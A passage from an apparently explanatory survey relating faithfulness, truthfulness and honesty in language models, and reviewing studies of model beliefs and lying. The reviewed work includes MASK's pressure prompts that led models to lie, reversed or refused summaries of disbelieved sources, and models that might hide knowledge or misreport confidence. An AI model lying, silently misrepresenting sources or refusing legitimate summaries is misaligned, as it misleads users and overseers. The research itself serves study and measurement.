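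Calibration also has a history in both lines of research. In 2021, Askell and colleagues treated it as part of honesty, and Xiao and Wang linked hallucination to a model's uncertainty. Xiao and Wang wanted to predict errors and avoid them during decoding, while Askell and colleagues wanted the assistant to tell users how sure it was. Later definitions of hallucination as a *confident* falsehood are closer to Askell and colleagues' aim.

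The two groups also explained some errors in the same way, with no sign that either borrowed from the other. NLP researchers blamed reference texts that contained facts missing from the source, and Schulman blamed contractors' answers that contained facts the model had not learned. In both cases, training a model to imitate the text rewards it for making statements it has no basis for. NLP researchers can compare each reference with its source and remove the mismatched pairs, but fixing the problem Schulman described requires finding out which facts the model has learned.

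NLP researchers paid much less attention to belief and deception. The 2022 survey distinguished hallucination, faithfulness and factuality, all of which concern what the text agrees with. It took the word "hallucination" from psychology, where it means an unreal perception that feels real, but did not discuss whether a language model has anything comparable to a perception or a belief. Van Deemter was an exception, suggesting in 2024 that researchers borrow from logics of belief and intention. Most researchers had little reason to take up the subject. They could find an unsupported sentence in a medical summary without knowing what the model believed, and the sentence could harm a patient either way. Alignment researchers cared about belief because they expected later systems to have reasons to mislead people, but they too had put it aside in their work on InstructGPT.

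### Error and dishonesty under one heading

By 2026, policy documents were using the combined vocabulary. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, puts accidental error and deliberate dishonesty under one heading. This grouping makes sense for people who rely on an assistant, because both leave them with a false belief and some remedies, such as checking claims against evidence, work for both.

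The shared heading is less useful for finding the cause, because it records only whether a sentence is made up. InstructGPT's answer about the socks could be a plain mistake by a model that had rarely seen a false premise. It could also be a deception in Kenton and colleagues' sense, if contractors had ranked answers higher for sounding well informed and training had favored "some experts believe" for that reason. More training examples with false premises might fix the mistake, but fixing the deception would require changing what the contractors rewarded.

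## How faithfulness, truthfulness and honesty relate

A made-up sentence may be a mistake or a deception, depending partly on what the system believes. To compare that question with the older one about sources, it helps to write faithfulness in the logical form that Evans and colleagues used for truthfulness and honesty. If $D$ is the source and $D \models S$ means that it entails the statement $S$, then

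$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Faithful:} \quad & \forall S\ (\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow D \models S) \\
\text{Truthful:} \quad & \forall S\ (\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)) \\
\text{Honest:} \quad & \forall S\ (\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))
\end{aligned}$$

*Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes truthfulness as a special case of faithfulness, in which the source is a collection of true knowledge about the world. Honesty fits the same pattern if the source is the system's own beliefs. Each property therefore keeps a system's statements within some body of claims, and one property implies another only if the first body of claims lies inside the second:

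- A faithful system is truthful if everything its source entails is true.
- A faithful system is honest if it believes everything its source entails.
- An honest system is truthful if all its beliefs are true.

Conversely, truthfulness and honesty imply faithfulness only under conditions that rarely hold. A truthful system is faithful only if its source covers every truth the system states. The memo about the Sydney Harbour Bridge doesn't mention that Jack Lang opened it, so a summary that adds this fact is truthful but unfaithful. An honest system is faithful only if its source supports every belief the system states.

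A system can also believe what a source says without believing everything that follows from it. For example, it could believe the running times of three films without ever having added them up. If it then gives the right total without believing it, it is faithful to the source but not honest.

Evans and colleagues wrote that a fully truthful system is "almost guaranteed" to be honest. This prediction about how systems become truthful is plausible for one that answers all kinds of questions from memory. But a system can also be truthful by copying an accurate source, without believing what it says. For example, a 2017 template that put basketball statistics into fixed sentences was as truthful as the tables it used.

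Benchmark scores for factuality and honesty can also diverge. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for government use in Dutch, gave GPT-5 the highest score for factuality (0.76) and the lowest for honesty (0.14). The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. Across all the models, however, higher factuality went with slightly higher honesty. A model can also score low on honesty without stating things it disbelieves, because many researchers count admitting ignorance as part of honesty.

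### The eight cases

Suppose someone asks when the bridge opened and the system replies with a year, stated as a plain fact. The correct year is 1932. Varying the memo, the system's belief and its answer gives every combination of the three properties:

| Memo gives | System believes | System states | Faithful | True | Honest | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 1932 | 1932 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accurate report |
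| 1932 | 1923 | 1932 | Yes | Yes | No | Report of a correct source that the system disbelieves |
| 1923 | 1932 | 1932 | No | Yes | Yes | Silent correction |
| 1923 | No particular year | 1932 | No | Yes | No | Lucky guess |
| 1923 | 1923 | 1923 | Yes | No | Yes | Sincere repetition of the memo's mistake |
| 1923 | 1932 | 1923 | Yes | No | No | Report of a false source that the system disbelieves |
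| 1932 | 1923 | 1923 | No | No | Yes | Sincere mistake despite a correct source |
| 1932 | 1932 | 1923 | No | No | No | Lie |

The lucky guess counts as dishonest because the system presents as fact something it does not believe. An unlucky guess would have the same three entries as the lie, so the three properties do not distinguish bluffing from lying. Distinguishing them requires a further test, such as whether the system meant to mislead or whether training selected the falsehood because of its benefit.

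*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a widely used model answers a general-knowledge question wrongly, it has more likely made something up than learned a false belief. The hypothesis excludes questions like those in TruthfulQA, which target popular misconceptions. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures and dishonesty. A wrong guess is both, since the model doesn't know the answer and doesn't believe what it states.

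### "According to the memo"

A system that disbelieves the memo but repeats 1923 fails two of the three tests, although an archivist may want exactly that answer. The problem disappears if it writes, "According to the memo, the bridge opened in 1923." That sentence is true, and it is honest as long as the system believes that the memo gives this year. In general,

$$\text{true}(\text{“According to } D, S\text{”}) \iff D \models S.$$

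The right-hand side is the condition for $S$ to be faithful. Testing whether the bare sentence is faithful is therefore the same as testing whether the prefixed sentence is true, which is how the attribution test by Rashkin and colleagues works. But the prefixed sentence is about the memo rather than the bridge, so it can be true even though the memo gives the wrong year.

Summaries often omit a prefix such as "according to the source" because readers assume it. The rubric for summaries of medical records in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) relies on this convention. It does not count an error when a summary repeats a medically implausible statement from a clinician's note.

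In a chat, the same sentence can be ambiguous. A user who uploads the memo and asks when the bridge opened may want either the date in the memo or the actual date. For ambiguous statements, Evans and colleagues suggested scoring the accuracy of each reading and weighting it by how likely listeners are to adopt it. If three-quarters of users would take "1923" as a report of the memo and the rest as a claim about the bridge, the answer scores $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.75$. With the prefix, it scores 1 because only the first reading remains.

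They would not penalize a system for repeating a falsehood from an outside source that it had good reason to trust. But if the developer had supplied the misleading memo, they would hold the developer responsible for the falsehood.

The source can also be the user. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) reports that when a user states a belief based on an incorrect claim, models often check the claim and fail to acknowledge the belief. If a user says "I believe the bridge opened in 1923" and the model is then asked what the user believes, it should answer 1923, even if the museum's page gives a different year.

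### Sources that models disbelieve

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models report such sources faithfully. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that each presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were identical except that one claim agreed with what models generally accept and the other conflicted with it. Each model summarized both, and a language model judged the summaries. The main measure was

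$$\text{gap} = \text{faithful rate (agreeing)} - \text{faithful rate (conflicting)}.$$

When asked directly for a summary, every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The effect was small on subjective topics, where models presumably had no firm belief. After instruction tuning, Tulu 3 70B, an open model, faithfully summarized 90.9% of the conflicting documents on safety-related topics. After further training on preferences, that fell to 36.3%, and 46.9% of its summaries stated the opposite of the document without any warning. Such a summary would tell readers something true about the world while misrepresenting the document.

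Some of the other failures do not violate the definition of faithfulness above. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on safety-related topics it refused to summarize 46.6% of the conflicting documents, and a refusal contains no claims about the document. Zahraei and colleagues also counted hedging, such as changing "confirmed" to "claims". This weakens the source's wording, but a document that says a study confirmed something also supports the statement that the study claims it.

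The distinction affects how common the problem looks. When asked directly to summarize 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models failed to do so faithfully in 37.2% to 45.7% of cases. Most failures were hedges. Only two of 4,592 responses reversed the claim without warning, a total that includes responses to prompts that asked for reasoning first.

A system can report a source it believes is wrong and still be open about its own view by adding a separate disclaimer, for example that the memo gives 1923 but the bridge opened in 1932. Zahraei and colleagues counted this as faithful. Strictly, the memo doesn't entail the disclaimer, so the definition of faithfulness has to apply only to what the system presents as a report. Instructions that forbid disclaimers can make a model less faithful. Gemma 3 12B had often relied on them, and when the researchers told models to summarize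 faithfully without adding any knowledge, opinion or judgment, its faithfulness on sensitive social and safety topics fell by 26.3 points.

### Misleading selections

Suppose an inspection report describes a bridge's north span as sound and its south span as cracked, and a system summarizes the report as "The north span is sound." The sentence is faithful and true, and the system believes it, but a reader will probably conclude that the bridge is safe.

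*Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) shows that even summaries made entirely of sentences copied from the source can change its meaning. For example, a copied "it" may seem to refer to something else when the summary leaves out the sentence before it. Such errors are hard to find automatically. The metric ExtEval detected only 28 of the 60 wrong references that people had marked.

All three definitions miss these cases because they test statements one at a time. Broader definitions would also test what a reasonable reader infers from the whole text. Evans and colleagues included this in their broad sense of truthfulness, and some NLP rubrics include a similar test. *HumaniBench* (2025), for instance, counts an omission against faithfulness only if it creates an implicit falsehood or misrepresents the source.

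Users can also ask follow-up questions, which Evans and colleagues called *truthfulness amplification*. For example, they might ask whether a day of research would significantly change their mind. A system that avoids stating falsehoods could not keep hiding the cracked south span by answering "no". This works only if the user thinks to ask and the system answers.

### Role-play

If a user asks a model to play a tour guide who gets every date wrong, and the model replies "The bridge opened in 1923", the reply is false and the model may not believe it. But the reply isn't dishonest, because neither the user nor the model takes it as a sincere claim. According to *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic calls speech such as playing a character or arguing as devil's advocate "performative assertions". So "states" in the definitions of truthfulness and honesty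 has to mean "sincerely asserts".

Faithfulness still applies. The source is the user's description of the character, so a guide who gave the correct year would be unfaithful to it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses "contextual truthfulness" for agreement with a context that may be fictional, which is close to what summarization researchers call faithfulness. The exemption ends when the user stops playing the game and asks for the real date.

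### A summarizer that cannot abstain

A system that says nothing meets all three definitions, but some systems have to produce an answer. A summarizer can usually stay faithful by copying a sentence from its source. That doesn't help if a form requires the year a bridge opened and the source memo doesn't give one. Any year the system enters is then unfaithful, and it is also dishonest if the system has no belief about the date.

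Zahraei and colleagues tried something similar. They prevented hedging by making models label the relation between a document and a claim instead of summarizing, but this did not make the models report the documents more faithfully. On safety-related topics, the average gap for 19 open-weight checkpoints was 33.0 points with labels and 30.6 points when the models answered a question in one sentence.

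Under the negligence standard, whoever designed the form is to blame. Evans and colleagues wanted evaluators to compare a statement with what other AI systems would say in the same situation, including "I don't know". They also opposed making allowances for a particular system's weakness, because developers might then release weak systems on purpose. Under this standard, a false year is negligent if comparable systems would have left the field blank.

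### Intrinsic errors and misreading

Terms from one field do not translate directly into terms from the other. An intrinsic error is any misrepresentation of the source, whatever its cause. Misreading often explains such errors in older summarizers that copied the right words and combined them wrongly. But a summarizer that reads the memo correctly and silently corrects its date from 1923 to 1932 also makes an intrinsic error.

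The reversed summaries by Tulu 3 are hard to explain as misreading, because models summarized nearly all the agreeing versions faithfully, and these differed only in the claim. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated preference training with data that favored faithful summaries, one model's gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. An intrinsic error is therefore better evidence of misreading when the model has no view of its own on the subject.

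### Extrinsic errors and fabrication

Extrinsic errors add information, and the medical-records rubric similarly separates fabrication from falsification, which means distorting what the notes contain. But "fabrication" suggests that the writer had no basis for the addition, which is wrong when a summary correctly expands "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", and for the BBC journalists who added background they knew.

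An addition that the source does not support is a fabrication only if the system did not believe it. If the system did believe it, the addition is background knowledge or a sincere mistake. Annotators who see only the source and the summary can identify an extrinsic error, but they cannot tell which of the three it is.

### Hallucination and negligent falsehood

The match is closest for the later sense of hallucination, a confident false statement about something easy to check. Neither term depends on why the system made the statement, so both are easier to apply than "lie".

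In the older sense of hallucination, a correct year that the source does not support is still a hallucination. A system that repeats 1923 from the memo when it could have checked the museum's page has stated a negligent falsehood, but it has not hallucinated, because the year came from its source. The chatbot that lies about how many jackets are in stock also breaks the negligence rule, but calling its claim a hallucination would make the lie sound like an accident.

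As AI systems improve, an obscure false claim that was excusable in 2021 may count as negligent in 2026, but whether the claim is faithful to its source doesn't change.

Errors can also count differently under the two standards. An output fails the attribution test if even one detail is unsupported. Evans and colleagues suggested a penalty of $(1 - \text{accuracy})^a$, where a higher $a$ gives more weight to severe falsehoods. With $a = 3$, a statement with an accuracy of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.125, so eight such statements have the same total penalty as one complete falsehood.

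### Attribution as a substitute for honesty

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, note that some researchers measure honesty by whether external sources support what a model says. This is reasonable in their own experiment, where a model played a tour guide who knew the value of every mushroom color and texture, and gave a tourist one piece of information to help them choose a mushroom. If spots were worth +1, "Spots are +1" counted as honest and "Spots are +2" as dishonest, even if the exaggeration led the tourist to a better mushroom.

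All the relevant facts were in the prompt, they were true within the game, and the model had no reason to doubt them. What the prompt supported, what was true and what the model believed were therefore the same, so one test could check all three. Liu and colleagues found that asking models to reason before answering made several of them more helpful but less honest.

Outside such a setting, the substitution fails. A system can cite a source it disbelieves, or pick the one source that suits its purpose. It can also be honest without citing a source, as when it admits that it doesn't know the answer. Attribution is useful because it lets a reader judge the source without having to trust the system or assume anything about what it believes.

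### Whether models have beliefs

Honesty has no meaning for a system without beliefs, and researchers disagree about whether language models have any. On one view, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked models 16 questions, some about the probability of an event and others about a decision that depended on it.

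They then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number per case, $z$, representing the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$, they assumed

$$\text{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where the logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A stronger belief must therefore make the decision more likely, and the fitted values $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine where the model switches from no to yes. With $z$ estimated from only some of a model's answers, the formula predicted the others well for the most capable models, ranking cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. It worked much less well for weaker models.

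The strongest models also responded consistently when the researchers reworded a decision. For example, a bet that gains four points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning exceeds 20%, and the same threshold applies to a medical test if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often changed their decisions at different probabilities in equivalent problems like these.

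Even capable models' beliefs depend partly on the conversation. In the two models that Smolin and Wilder examined for this, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from the reasoning the model had already written. A test of honesty should therefore compare a statement with what the model believes at that point in the conversation, since it might believe something else in another run.

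*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives the opposite answer. It argues that models learn only to predict tokens, so any beliefs they have are about statistical relations between tokens, and any intention they have is to predict the next one. On this view, a model has no belief about the bridge and does not mean to tell anyone about it. The argument fits pretraining better than RLHF, which rewards whole responses that people prefer. A model's training objective also does not settle what it learns.

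Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Researchers' frequent talk of model beliefs doesn't settle the question either, because, as *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out, everyone who thinks that models have minds could be mistaken.

If the skeptics are right, the honesty column disappears and the eight cases become four. Faithfulness and truthfulness still apply, as long as "what the system states" means what a reader would take its words to mean. So do attribution and negligence, because neither requires access to a system's beliefs. But there would be no difference between a silent correction and a lucky guess, or between a sincere mistake and a lie.

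The definitions of lying and deception based on benefit would recover part of the last distinction, because they do not require the system to believe anything.

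## Testing what a model knows, 2022 to 2026

A false sentence reads the same whether the model was ignorant, mistaken or lying. To tell these cases apart, researchers compared the sentence with other evidence, such as the model's estimate of whether it was right, the activity inside the network, or its answers when they asked the question differently. Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to belief, but the tests can show which errors a model could have avoided.

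### Self-assessed confidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of them without preference training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. This held even on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, where larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones. A model that repeats a misconception in its own words may therefore still recognize the truth among several options. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply.

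They also had the models evaluate their own answers. After a model answered a question, they gave it the question again with its "proposed answer" and had it choose between (A) True and (B) False. The probability it assigned to (A) is called *P(True)*. Without worked examples, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. With them, answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be correct than the model's answers overall.

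A third measure, *P(IK)*, short for "I know", estimates the probability that the model knows the answer to a question before it responds. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. For each answer, they added a copy of the question to the training data, labeled "I know" if the answer was correct and "I don't know" if it was not. They then trained the model with an extra output to predict the label. The table shows how well a 52-billion-parameter model separated questions it could usually answer from those it could not, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

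| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Math word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia questions taught the model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. This ability partly carried over to other tasks, but the estimates there were often badly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, adding a Wikipedia article with the answer raised it from 18% to 78%.

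P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data. Model A's P(IK) averaged 46.3% on questions that only A answered correctly and 40.8% on questions that only B answered correctly. Model B's averaged 47.7% on the questions only B got right and 40.9% on those only A got right. P(IK) therefore partly reflected something specific to each model, but gaps of five to seven points suggest that general difficulty accounted for much of the estimate.

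These measures detect missing knowledge better than false beliefs. A model that had learned that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923 should give that wrong answer a high P(True). Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis did not separate the truth from what people say and did not address deception. A model that had learned to mislead people could also misreport its confidence.

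### Probes of internal states

Researchers can examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, instead of relying on its reports. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. If people supply the training labels, the probe may learn to predict what people consider true rather than what the model represents as true.

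*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which needs no such labels:

1. A program turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No".
2. The model processes both, and the program records the activations. It subtracts the average for all "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the word.
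3. A probe gives the two statements probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training adjusts it to reduce the average of

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second term penalizes the probe for giving both statements 0.5. For the question of whether the bridge opened in 1932, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

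Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It stayed accurate when prompts encouraged the models to answer wrongly. This matters for honesty because it suggests that a correct answer can still be detected inside a model that outputs a false one.

However, properties other than truth also satisfy the formula. Suppose a text mentions a character, Alice, who has an opinion on every question, so that exactly one statement in each pair agrees with her. A probe that gives that statement 1 and the other 0 has zero loss, even if Alice is always wrong. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raised this objection and showed that adding a character's opinion to the text could lead the probe to track that opinion instead of truth.

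*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the statements, the words "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. The paper instead groups similar activations and adjusts each group separately. This removes some distracting features but does not separate what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know.

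In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes on labeled examples to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The signal was strongest at the tokens containing the answer. They also found that a model could encode the correct answer yet repeatedly generate a wrong one. But probes trained on one dataset often failed on others, which is evidence against a single internal marker of truth.

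A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to produce its answer. A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Semantic entropy

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers when sampled repeatedly. Comparing the exact words would exaggerate the disagreement, since "1932" and "It opened in 1932" mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. Many consistency metrics also use entailment, but they compare a model's output with a source instead of comparing its answers with one another.

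If $p(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers to question $x$ that have meaning $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x).$$

Suppose a model gives these ten answers when asked when the bridge opened:

| Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | "1932" (three times), "In 1932", "It opened in 1932", "The year was 1932" | 0.6 |
| 1923 | "1923" (twice), "It opened in 1923" | 0.3 |
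| 1930 | "1930" | 0.1 |

With the shares as probabilities, the semantic entropy is about 0.90. The entropy of the exact wordings is about 1.83, because each phrasing counts as a separate answer. The semantic entropy would be zero if all ten answers had meant the same year, whether 1932 or 1923.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy as a hallucination detector in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, its AUC for separating correct answers from wrong ones was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy and 0.70 for P(True). They aimed only to detect what they called *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and did not expect the method to catch errors a model makes consistently.

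Later experiments showed that consistent errors are common. In one, Mistral and Qwen models kept repeating the same wrong name. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied errors on questions that models could otherwise answer correctly. For three instruction-tuned models, 15% to 31% of these errors counted as certain when measured by semantic entropy.

Semantic entropy can help distinguish an unlucky guess from a lie, which the standards of faithfulness, truth and honesty cannot do. A guess should vary in meaning between samples, while a lie that serves a purpose should recur. But a sincere false belief should also recur, so low entropy cannot show whether the model is lying or mistaken.

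### Honesty as admitting ignorance

*Alignment for Honesty* defines an honest model as one that answers questions it knows and admits when it does not know. The authors, Yang and colleagues, took this idea from the *Analects* of Confucius. Let $k(x)$ be 1 if the model knows the answer to question $x$ and −1 if it does not. Let $c(x, y)$ be 1 if its response $y$ is correct, 0 if it is wrong, and −1 if it says "I don't know". The response is honest if

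$$k(x) \cdot c(x, y) = 1.$$

Nobody can observe $k(x)$ directly, so the researchers estimated it from the model's behavior. For example, they counted a model as knowing an answer if at least a set fraction of its sampled responses were correct.

To evaluate training for honesty, they compared a model's responses before and after it. The *prudence score* is based on questions that the model did not answer correctly either before or after training, and gives the share on which it now admits ignorance. The *over-conservativeness score* is the share of previously correct answers that it now withholds. These are combined as

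$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{prudence} + 1 - \text{over-conservativeness}\big).$$

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly. After training, it declines 30 of the 40 and 6 of the 60, and its other answers do not change. Its prudence is 0.75, its over-conservativeness is 0.10 and its honesty is 0.825. The over-conservativeness score keeps a model from getting full marks by declining everything, which is possible with TruthfulQA's truth score.

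Because the definition depends on correct answers, it does not account for sincere mistakes. A model that believes the bridge opened in 1923 and says so counts as not knowing the answer and scores zero, although Evans and colleagues would call it honest. A model that consistently hid what it knew would also count as not knowing the answer, and would get credit for saying "I don't know".

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, avoided estimating each model's knowledge by choosing questions it should be unable to answer. Their 3,000 questions ask about invented people and things, events after the model's training data ends, very obscure facts, and values missing from a supplied document. If $n$ is the number of responses, $r$ the number of unqualified correct answers and $w$ the number of unqualified wrong ones, two of their three scores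 are

$$\text{restraint} = 1 - \frac{r + w}{n}, \qquad \text{hallucination resistance} = 1 - \frac{w}{n}.$$

The third score compares the model's stated confidence with its accuracy, using only the questions it answered without qualification. The combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models. Nearly all of them did very well on a separate test of finding information in a document, so the low scores do not come from an inability to read.

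Obscure facts are a problem for this measure because a model may know some of them, and answering one correctly without hedging lowers its restraint score. The questions about invented things and missing values give the clearest evidence, since no model can know the answers. Even on these questions, a confident reply shows a lack of caution but not whether the model believed what it said. Şenol and colleagues describe the measure as "fully behavioral" and do not claim that it reveals what a model knows internally.

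### MASK: belief under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested whether models contradict what they say in neutral conditions when they have a reason to. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge and has 1,500 examples, 500 of which the researchers kept private to check whether developers were fitting their models to the public ones. One example concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test works as follows:

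1. A *pressure prompt* gives the model an incentive to say something false. It might, for instance, make the model a press officer whose employer wants the rate to look lower.
2. In separate conversations, neutral prompts ask the model for the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two more prompts ask about related details.
3. A language model extracts the claim from each response. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief $B$.
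4. A program compares $B$ with the statement $S$ made under pressure. The model has lied if $S \neq B$.

An evasive answer does not count as a lie, nor does any answer from a model without a consistent belief. Accuracy is measured separately, by comparing $B$ with the truth, so if a model believes the rate was 8% but says 11.4%, the test counts its statement as a lie even though 11.4% is correct. On 150 examples, the automatic procedure agreed with the researchers' hand labels 86.4% of the time.

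No model in the main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63.0%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, the lowest lie rate of the ten models in the published table. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates do not describe current ones.

Across 27 models, the amount of computation used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Larger models had learned more facts but were not more likely to state them under pressure. This supports the view that a rising score on a factual test is not evidence of growing honesty.

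However, the scoring may partly explain the negative correlation. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, and a model cannot count as lying on an example where its neutral answers are inconsistent. Suppose two models each contradict 40% of their beliefs under pressure. If the smaller model has a consistent belief in 50% of the examples and the larger in 90%, they will lie in 20% and 36% of all examples, respectively. The correlation could then be negative even if size had no effect on how readily a model contradicts itself.

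Some contradictions may also not be lies. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types of pressure prompt. Some put the model in a position to deceive its user, for example by having it hide facts given in its instructions or stand by an earlier falsehood. Others ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation. Disinformation does not deceive the user who requested it, although it may deceive later readers. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious role-play and chose text that could plausibly mislead someone, but they designed the examples to involve an intent to deceive and did not test whether the model had one.

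As a check on MASK's labels, GPT-4o was asked afterwards about its statements, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases. This makes a simple labeling error less likely, but a model can recognize a sentence as false when rereading it without having judged it false at the time. The strongest evidence that MASK measures something like lying is that the model repeatedly gives one answer in neutral conditions and a different one when it has a reason to.

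Two attempts to improve honesty had limited success. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Training the models' activations to resemble those produced by honest prompts raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points.

### HACK: errors despite knowledge

Simhi and colleagues found similar contradictions without giving models a reason to lie. They tested three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on trivia questions and questions people had typed into Google. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right all six times and as not knowing it if it was never right. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between.

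The researchers then changed the prompt to demand accuracy, imitate a hesitant user, or describe a student who only needed to pass a test. On questions the models had answered correctly all six times, they now gave wrong answers in 3.7% to 6.4% of the trivia cases and 7.1% to 13.9% of the others. Told to give only correct information, one model changed its answer about a solid with five flat faces from "pentahedron" to "pentagon". The instruction may not have caused such changes, because the new prompts also had one worked example instead of three.

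To check their classification, Simhi and colleagues *steered* the models by changing their activations during generation. If $F$ is the average activation for correct answers and $H$ the average for wrong ones, steering replaces an activation $E$ with

$$E' = E + \alpha(F - H),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This adds no facts, so it should mainly help a model that already has the answer. On the trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of errors without it. The difference supports the classification, though most errors of both kinds remained.

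They also divided errors by certainty, measured from the model's token probabilities or semantic entropy:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

*Certainty misalignment* accounted for 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, questions and measure. These errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. Methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low worked well at preventing errors overall but much less well at preventing these. Probes did better, especially after training on more examples of these errors.

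Simhi and colleagues compare errors a model makes despite knowing the answer to dishonesty as Evans and colleagues define it, because the output conflicts with what the model knows. By that standard, a slip of memory is also dishonest. HACK and MASK both compare a model's answers under different prompts, but only MASK's prompts supply a motive for answering falsely. The wrong answer "Pentagon" in HACK serves no obvious purpose, and the model may have believed it at the time. HACK is therefore good evidence that a model can fail to use what it has learned, but weak evidence that the model said something it disbelieved.

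### Errors that rephrasing corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used rephrasing to classify errors. They asked each question in up to 30 equivalent wordings, with several instructions and decoding settings. If the model's answer to the original question was wrong, the error received one of three labels:

- *Semantic illusion*: at least one version of the question gets a correct answer.
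- *Expressed uncertainty*: no version gets a correct answer, but the model expresses doubt in at least one.
- *Confabulation*: every version gets a wrong answer, without any expression of doubt.

Kim and colleagues count only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, because they define hallucination as a confident error. Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for wrong answers that change arbitrarily. Kim and colleagues' "confident" also differs from HACK's "certain", because they consider a model confident if it names the wrong person without hedging, even if it gave the name a low probability.

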